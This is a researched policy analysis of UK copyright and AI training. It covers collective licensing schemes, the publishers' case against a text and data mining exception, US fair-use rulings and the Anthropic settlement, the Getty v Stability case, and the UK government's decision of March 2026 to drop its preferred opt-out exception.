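An extended licence would make the scheme far more useful to developers, who would no longer have to worry about the occasional contributor who hadn't signed up. It would also let them use works without asking, which is what writers disliked about the government's proposed exception with an opt-out. ALCS could fairly reply that its licence, unlike the government's exception, would pay people. Still, 91% of ALCS's own respondents wanted to be asked, and someone who has never heard of ALCS is unlikely to opt out of its licence.

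In October 2026 a group of rightsholders' organisations wrote to the Australian prime minister to oppose reported plans that included a form of extended collective licensing. Their letter, published by the News Media Alliance (2026), warned that the plans would reduce rightsholders' control by "flipping the default" and would destroy voluntary licensing markets. Part of their objection was to a separate proposal to shield developers that paid into a fund. But British publishers have spent years arguing against opt-outs, and they seem unlikely to be much happier with one run by ALCS.

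### Whether developers have a reason to buy

West gave Press Gazette three reasons why large AI companies would want the licence. Publishers are blocking automated collection on more of the web, so good text is getting harder to find. Lawsuits are multiplying, which makes a licence look quicker and safer. And the companies are realising that they can't keep "starving" the people who produce what their models learn from.

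The argument about access is the most convincing, at least for specialist text that isn't on the open web. Developers complain that they can't clear permission for so many works, and West answers that collecting societies have 40 years' experience of doing it. He is right about the paperwork, but CLA can't license a publisher that hasn't opted in. Wolters Kluwer, writing about European law, calls voluntary collective licensing "useful but insufficient" as a complement to the existing rules.

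Legal safety is a weaker selling point while the scheme is small. A company that trains on millions of books gains little protection from licensing a few thousand of them. PLS's conference notes also record an American ruling that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so a developer in the United States may think that buying and scanning a copy is enough.

West's third reason has a free-rider problem. Every developer benefits if authors can still afford to write, but each would be better off if its competitors paid them instead.

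Direct deals may also weaken the collective licence, although CLA tells publishers that the two will complement each other. A large publisher can sign its own contracts and opt in as well, but one with a valuable catalogue will usually try to license it directly, at a price it sets, and may withhold its best titles from the collective licence to avoid undercutting itself. The more publishers do this, the less the collective licence is worth to developers, and the less money there is to share among the small publishers it was designed for.

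Small specialist publishers have the best chance of avoiding this, because their text is harder to replace. PLS's notes list five kinds of text in particular demand for AI: news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works, and material in local or multiple languages. Novels and poetry aren't on the list, so a novelist with a small press could opt in, get paid on the same terms as everyone else, and still find that no developer particularly wanted novels.

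## Whether a copyright exception would undercut the market

The PA predicts that an exception would shrink the licensing market. Nobody can test this on British data, because Britain has never had an exception for commercial text and data mining. Whether the prediction is right depends mainly on why developers pay for licences now. An exception would remove their reason to pay if they do so because the law requires it, but most versions would leave them paying if they can't otherwise get access to the text.

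### Why the PA expects buyers to leave

Few companies would pay to license text that an exception let them copy for free. According to the UK Government, rightsholders told the consultation that they would be "competing with free". The effect on prices could matter as much as lost sales. A developer that can't agree a deal today must do without the text or risk a lawsuit. If it could copy the text legally, it would offer less for a licence, so a publisher could lose income even if it kept every customer.

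The PA's complaint that uncertainty holds buyers back has some official support. According to the UK Government's impact assessment, legal disputes make developers wary of investing in a business model that a court ruling could make obsolete. The Independent Publishers Guild told the consultation that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. The members still in discussions have the most to lose from the threat of an exception, since it gives buyers a good reason to wait. But this is an argument for deciding quickly, since Parliament could end the uncertainty either by passing an exception or by ruling one out.

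Rightsholders also make a legal argument based on the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties. An exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council told the consultation that both proposed exceptions failed every step. The second step matters most here because, if licensing journals for mining is a normal way to exploit them, an exception for mining conflicts with it. This gives the PA another reason to insist that the market is established.

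The Council cited a World Trade Organization (WTO) case from 2000, in which a panel ruled against an American law that let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that normal exploitation can include uses likely to acquire "considerable economic or practical importance", so a young licensing market could count. But it upheld a narrower exemption, partly because it saw little sign that copyright owners licensed the uses it covered. On that reasoning, the test probably gives copyright owners more protection against an exception for mining journals than against one for training on poetry. The EU, Japan and Singapore are bound by the same test and all have mining exceptions, which no country appears to have challenged at the WTO.

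### The case for an exception

AI developers argue that licensing can't supply text on the scale they need. A general-purpose model is trained on billions of items, and much of what is online has no ownership information. Technology companies told the consultation that a single work is likely to be worth very little to a model, so finding the owner of a blog post could cost more than the fee for using it. This is a good argument about the open web, but it is much weaker when applied to Taylor & Francis, which can license its whole catalogue in one contract.

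Start-ups object that licensing favours rich companies. Fees are now a small part of the industry's costs. The UK Government estimates that worldwide revenue from training datasets equals about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI in 2024. That share is low partly because developers have used so much text without paying, and it would rise if they had to license everything. A large company could afford the increase more easily than a start-up. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, therefore supported a broad exception with no opt-out.

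The BioIndustry Association, whose members include drug developers, said that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should be as free to analyse it with a computer as to read it. Its members may already pay for the journals they want to mine, and they object to paying again for permission to analyse them with software.

OpenAI told the consultation that American law, including fair use, gives it the certainty it needs to invest in the United States, and that Britain could offer the same certainty. Fair use is a flexible defence that lets American courts excuse some unlicensed copying. The Startup Coalition warned that developers would train on British works abroad anyway, leaving Britain without the economic benefit.

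These two claims are hard to reconcile. If training abroad continues whatever Parliament does, an exception would cost publishers little, but it would also bring little training to Britain. If it attracted a lot of training, it would put more licensing income at risk. The UK Government knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre, and it named energy costs and computing power as obstacles besides copyright. It also cited a survey in which about a third of UK AI start-ups were considering relocating. Just over 10% gave regulation as a reason, while more than 25% gave funding or access to a larger market.

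Much of the research comes from interested parties. The PA helped commission a review by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. Microsoft commissioned a survey by Public First, which found that 19% of UK firms already did some text and data mining, and a technology trade association commissioned research on investment. Academic work is more independent but doesn't settle much. One American study cited in the impact assessment associates fair-use regimes with 5.25% higher research spending by technology and hardware firms, but countries with fair use differ in many other ways. A theoretical model by Yang and Zhang (2025) suggests that lenient copyright improves AI without discouraging authors when existing data is abundant, but holds back later progress when data is scarce. Ordinary web prose could be an example of the first case and specialist journals of the second.

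### Can a licensing market justify the duty to license?

Critics can also call the PA's argument circular. Developers buy licences because the law requires them to. If Parliament removed that requirement, the market would shrink, but so would a market in compulsory licences to read books aloud if they became optional. Payment of a compulsory charge doesn't show that the charge is a good idea.

American judges have argued for decades about whether lost licensing income counts as harm to the market for a work, which courts must consider when weighing fair use. In 1994 an appeals court ruled that the oil company Texaco could not freely photocopy journal articles for its scientists, partly because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a collective body. Counting every lost fee as harm would be circular, because a fee is owed only if the use is not fair. To limit this problem,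 the court counted only lost income from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets".

Judges have also disagreed about whether lost licence fees for AI training count as market harm. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to train a rival search tool. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, he took into account harm to a "derivative market for data to train legal AIs". In June two judges in California declined to count such harm. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in licences for training. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the argument about lost fees as circular, but thought that large numbers of AI-written books could harm authors in a way that did count.

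The US Copyright Office took a middle position in May 2025. It said that the availability of licences that meet developers' needs weighs against fair use, but that there is no functioning market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. Applied to British publishing, this approach would favour academic publishers over most novelists.

Ross appealed. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that Thomson Reuters argued there was a potential market for training data, citing Ross's payment to a third party after being refused a licence. Ross replied that no such market existed, since nobody else had used the summaries for AI. On 29 September 2026 the appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

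Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court described its decision much more narrowly. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, using the material for a highly similar purpose. Ross's tool also generated no text and only returned passages from court judgments. Madigan (2026), writing for a rightsholders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still expects the reasoning to matter in other cases.

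For Parliament, the circularity objection is valid but limited, because it applies to copyright as a whole. The market for novels also exists because the law stops people from printing them freely, and few people think that makes the market illegitimate. Parliament would still have to ask whether licensing payments encourage enough new writing to justify their cost. The objection doesn't apply to payments for access, because a company that pays to get past a paywall is buying something it couldn't get for free even if copying were legal.

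### What the Anthropic settlement shows

Alsup's ruling led to the largest payment that authors and publishers have yet won from an AI company. He found that training on books could be fair use and that Anthropic could lawfully buy and scan printed books, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books before legal fees. The court approved the settlement in July 2026.

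Anthropic's settlement is weak evidence of what a developer would pay in Britain for permission to train, although the amount per title looks close to the $5,000 in HarperCollins's licensing deal. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, without proof of any loss, so Anthropic was paying to avoid a potentially ruinous verdict. British courts normally base damages on the claimant's loss, often measured as a reasonable licence fee.

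The Anthropic settlement covered past conduct and did not license future training. It also left out books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which probably excluded many British titles. Still, it made piracy look expensive, so developers that want books now have a stronger reason to get them lawfully. In the United States, however, they may only need to buy a copy.

### How the government's assessment separates the markets

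In its impact assessment, the UK Government did not put a monetary value on the effects of an exception because it thought the evidence was too weak. It explained how the effects would depend on what happens abroad and on whether works are publicly available or restricted. Anyone can read publicly available works online without a paywall or other barrier, while restricted works are behind such a barrier or in private collections. Officials think most licensing deals so far have been mainly for restricted works.

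They compared the options under two scenarios. In the first, developers keep training in permissive countries and license few publicly available works. In the second, foreign court rulings, new laws or better technical protection lead developers to license more of those works.

A broad British exception would do limited damage in the first case, since developers already use most publicly available text without paying. It could do a lot in the second, because if American courts made developers pay for web text while Britain let them copy it for free, some might move their training to Britain to avoid the fees. The government expects an exception to reduce licensing income but can't say by how much, mainly because the loss would depend on how large the market would otherwise have become. It adds that most of the savings would go to foreign developers, so Britain as a whole would lose from the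 transfer.

Works can also move from one type to the other. Reddit, the discussion site, once let automated programs collect its users' posts, but later began to require permission and sold licences to OpenAI and Google. The government expects an exception to push more websites to do the same, which could raise the price of their content and leave less for everyone to read. Small publishers would find this harder because they can't spend as much on blocking automated programs.

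### When a paywalled journal would keep its price

A copyright exception makes copying legal, but it doesn't oblige a publisher to hand over the text. A developer with no access to a journal would still have to buy access from the publisher, who could ask a high price. Informa called Microsoft's payment a fee for data access, and even with an exception, Informa could still charge for much of what Microsoft bought. The price might fall if developers decided that free web text was good enough, but this is less likely for medical trials than for general prose.

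Whether an exception would undercut the market depends largely on what counts as "lawful access", which every exception the government considered would require. The government gives a subscription as an example. Suppose a publisher sells a company a subscription for £100,000 a year, but would charge an AI developer £5 million to train on the same journals. If the exception covered anyone with a subscription, the developer could subscribe and train on the journals for £100,000.

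The government answers that publishers could include mining in the subscription price. That works well only if they can charge developers more than hospitals and can enforce contracts that forbid training. The existing exception for non-commercial research overrides contract terms that would prevent mining. If a commercial exception did the same, publishers might have to refuse to sell to developers.

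An exception would threaten the older trade in mining licences, the source of the £335 million figure, more than the deals with AI developers. A drug company that subscribes to a journal already has lawful access, so an exception would let it mine the journal without buying a further licence. This is the PA's best evidence that an exception would undercut a market, although it concerns pharmaceutical research much more than chatbots.

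Trade books could fare even worse. If buying a book counted as lawful access, as seems likely, a developer could buy a novel for £10, scan it and train on it. A licence would then be worth little more than the cost of buying and scanning the book. A HarperCollins author could still refuse the publisher's offer, but refusing would no longer prevent the developer from training on the book.

Some licences would still be necessary under an exception. The proposed exceptions covered copying for analysis but not showing the public substantial parts of a work, so a retrieval service that reproduced long passages would need permission. The EU may be moving in a similar direction. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini models infringe copyright.

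### Models trained abroad

British copyright law largely doesn't apply to training in other countries, which limits both the harm an exception could do and the protection publishers have now. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty continued to argue that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

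In November 2025 the High Court ruled that an AI model could be an infringing copy even though it isn't a physical object, but only if it contains copies of copyright works. The judge found that Stable Diffusion doesn't contain any. A developer can therefore train a model abroad on British books and sell the resulting service in Britain, as long as the model doesn't contain copies of the books.

Language models may give publishers a better case. A German court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, and the PA told the consultation that another model had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The judgment will leave some points open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

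In the announced deals, American companies bought licences from British publishers even though they could train in the United States and argue fair use there. They wanted text they couldn't otherwise get, protection from lawsuits, or both. A British exception wouldn't remove either reason, so it probably wouldn't end deals like Microsoft's with Informa. It would do more to lower the fees that publishers can charge companies working in Britain, such as drug firms and start-ups adapting a model with specialist text, because these companies are less able to move the work abroad.

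### The government's decision and the next dispute

On 18 March 2026, the UK Government dropped its preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out and decided not to pursue an exception without an opt-out "at this time". Its reasons were strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and unsettled law abroad. The PA therefore got the result it wanted without having persuaded ministers that an exception would certainly destroy the market. The government also declined to intervene in licensing or to change the law on models trained overseas.

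The government left open a narrower exception for science and research. This might let a company mine papers to look for new medicines, but not train a general-purpose chatbot or generate music that competes with the originals. The government expects the narrower exception to reduce licensing income less than a broad one would.

For publishing as a whole that is probably right. Software that searches for drug targets poses little threat to novelists. But companies doing research are the established customers for mining licences, and a journal publisher could lose much of that income under a "narrow" exception. The PA's opposition therefore makes sense, but its warning of even greater damage than under the abandoned proposal is hard to justify, since a commercial exception without an effective opt-out would have covered the same research and much else. Benjamin, in *Publishers welcome government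 walk back on opt-out copyright exception for AI companies*, reports that the News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, also urged ministers to dismiss an exception for "science and research" swiftly.

The PA also wants a law requiring developers to disclose what they train on. More than 90% of consultation respondents agreed that developers should reveal their sources, though many technology companies wanted only general, voluntary summaries. The government chose to develop best practice with industry first and to keep legislation under review. Disclosure would help a small publisher find out whether a developer had used its books, but under the Getty ruling the publisher might learn that the copying took place lawfully in another country.

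By autumn it was unclear who in government was in charge of AI and copyright. In its letter of 13 October 2026, the House of Commons committee that asked about collective licensing also asked Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, which minister and department were responsible for it after a reorganisation. The committee asked when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their works online, including best practice on transparency, and requested answers by 30 October. No reply appears to have been published by early December. The government had neither introduced a new exception nor ruled one out for research.
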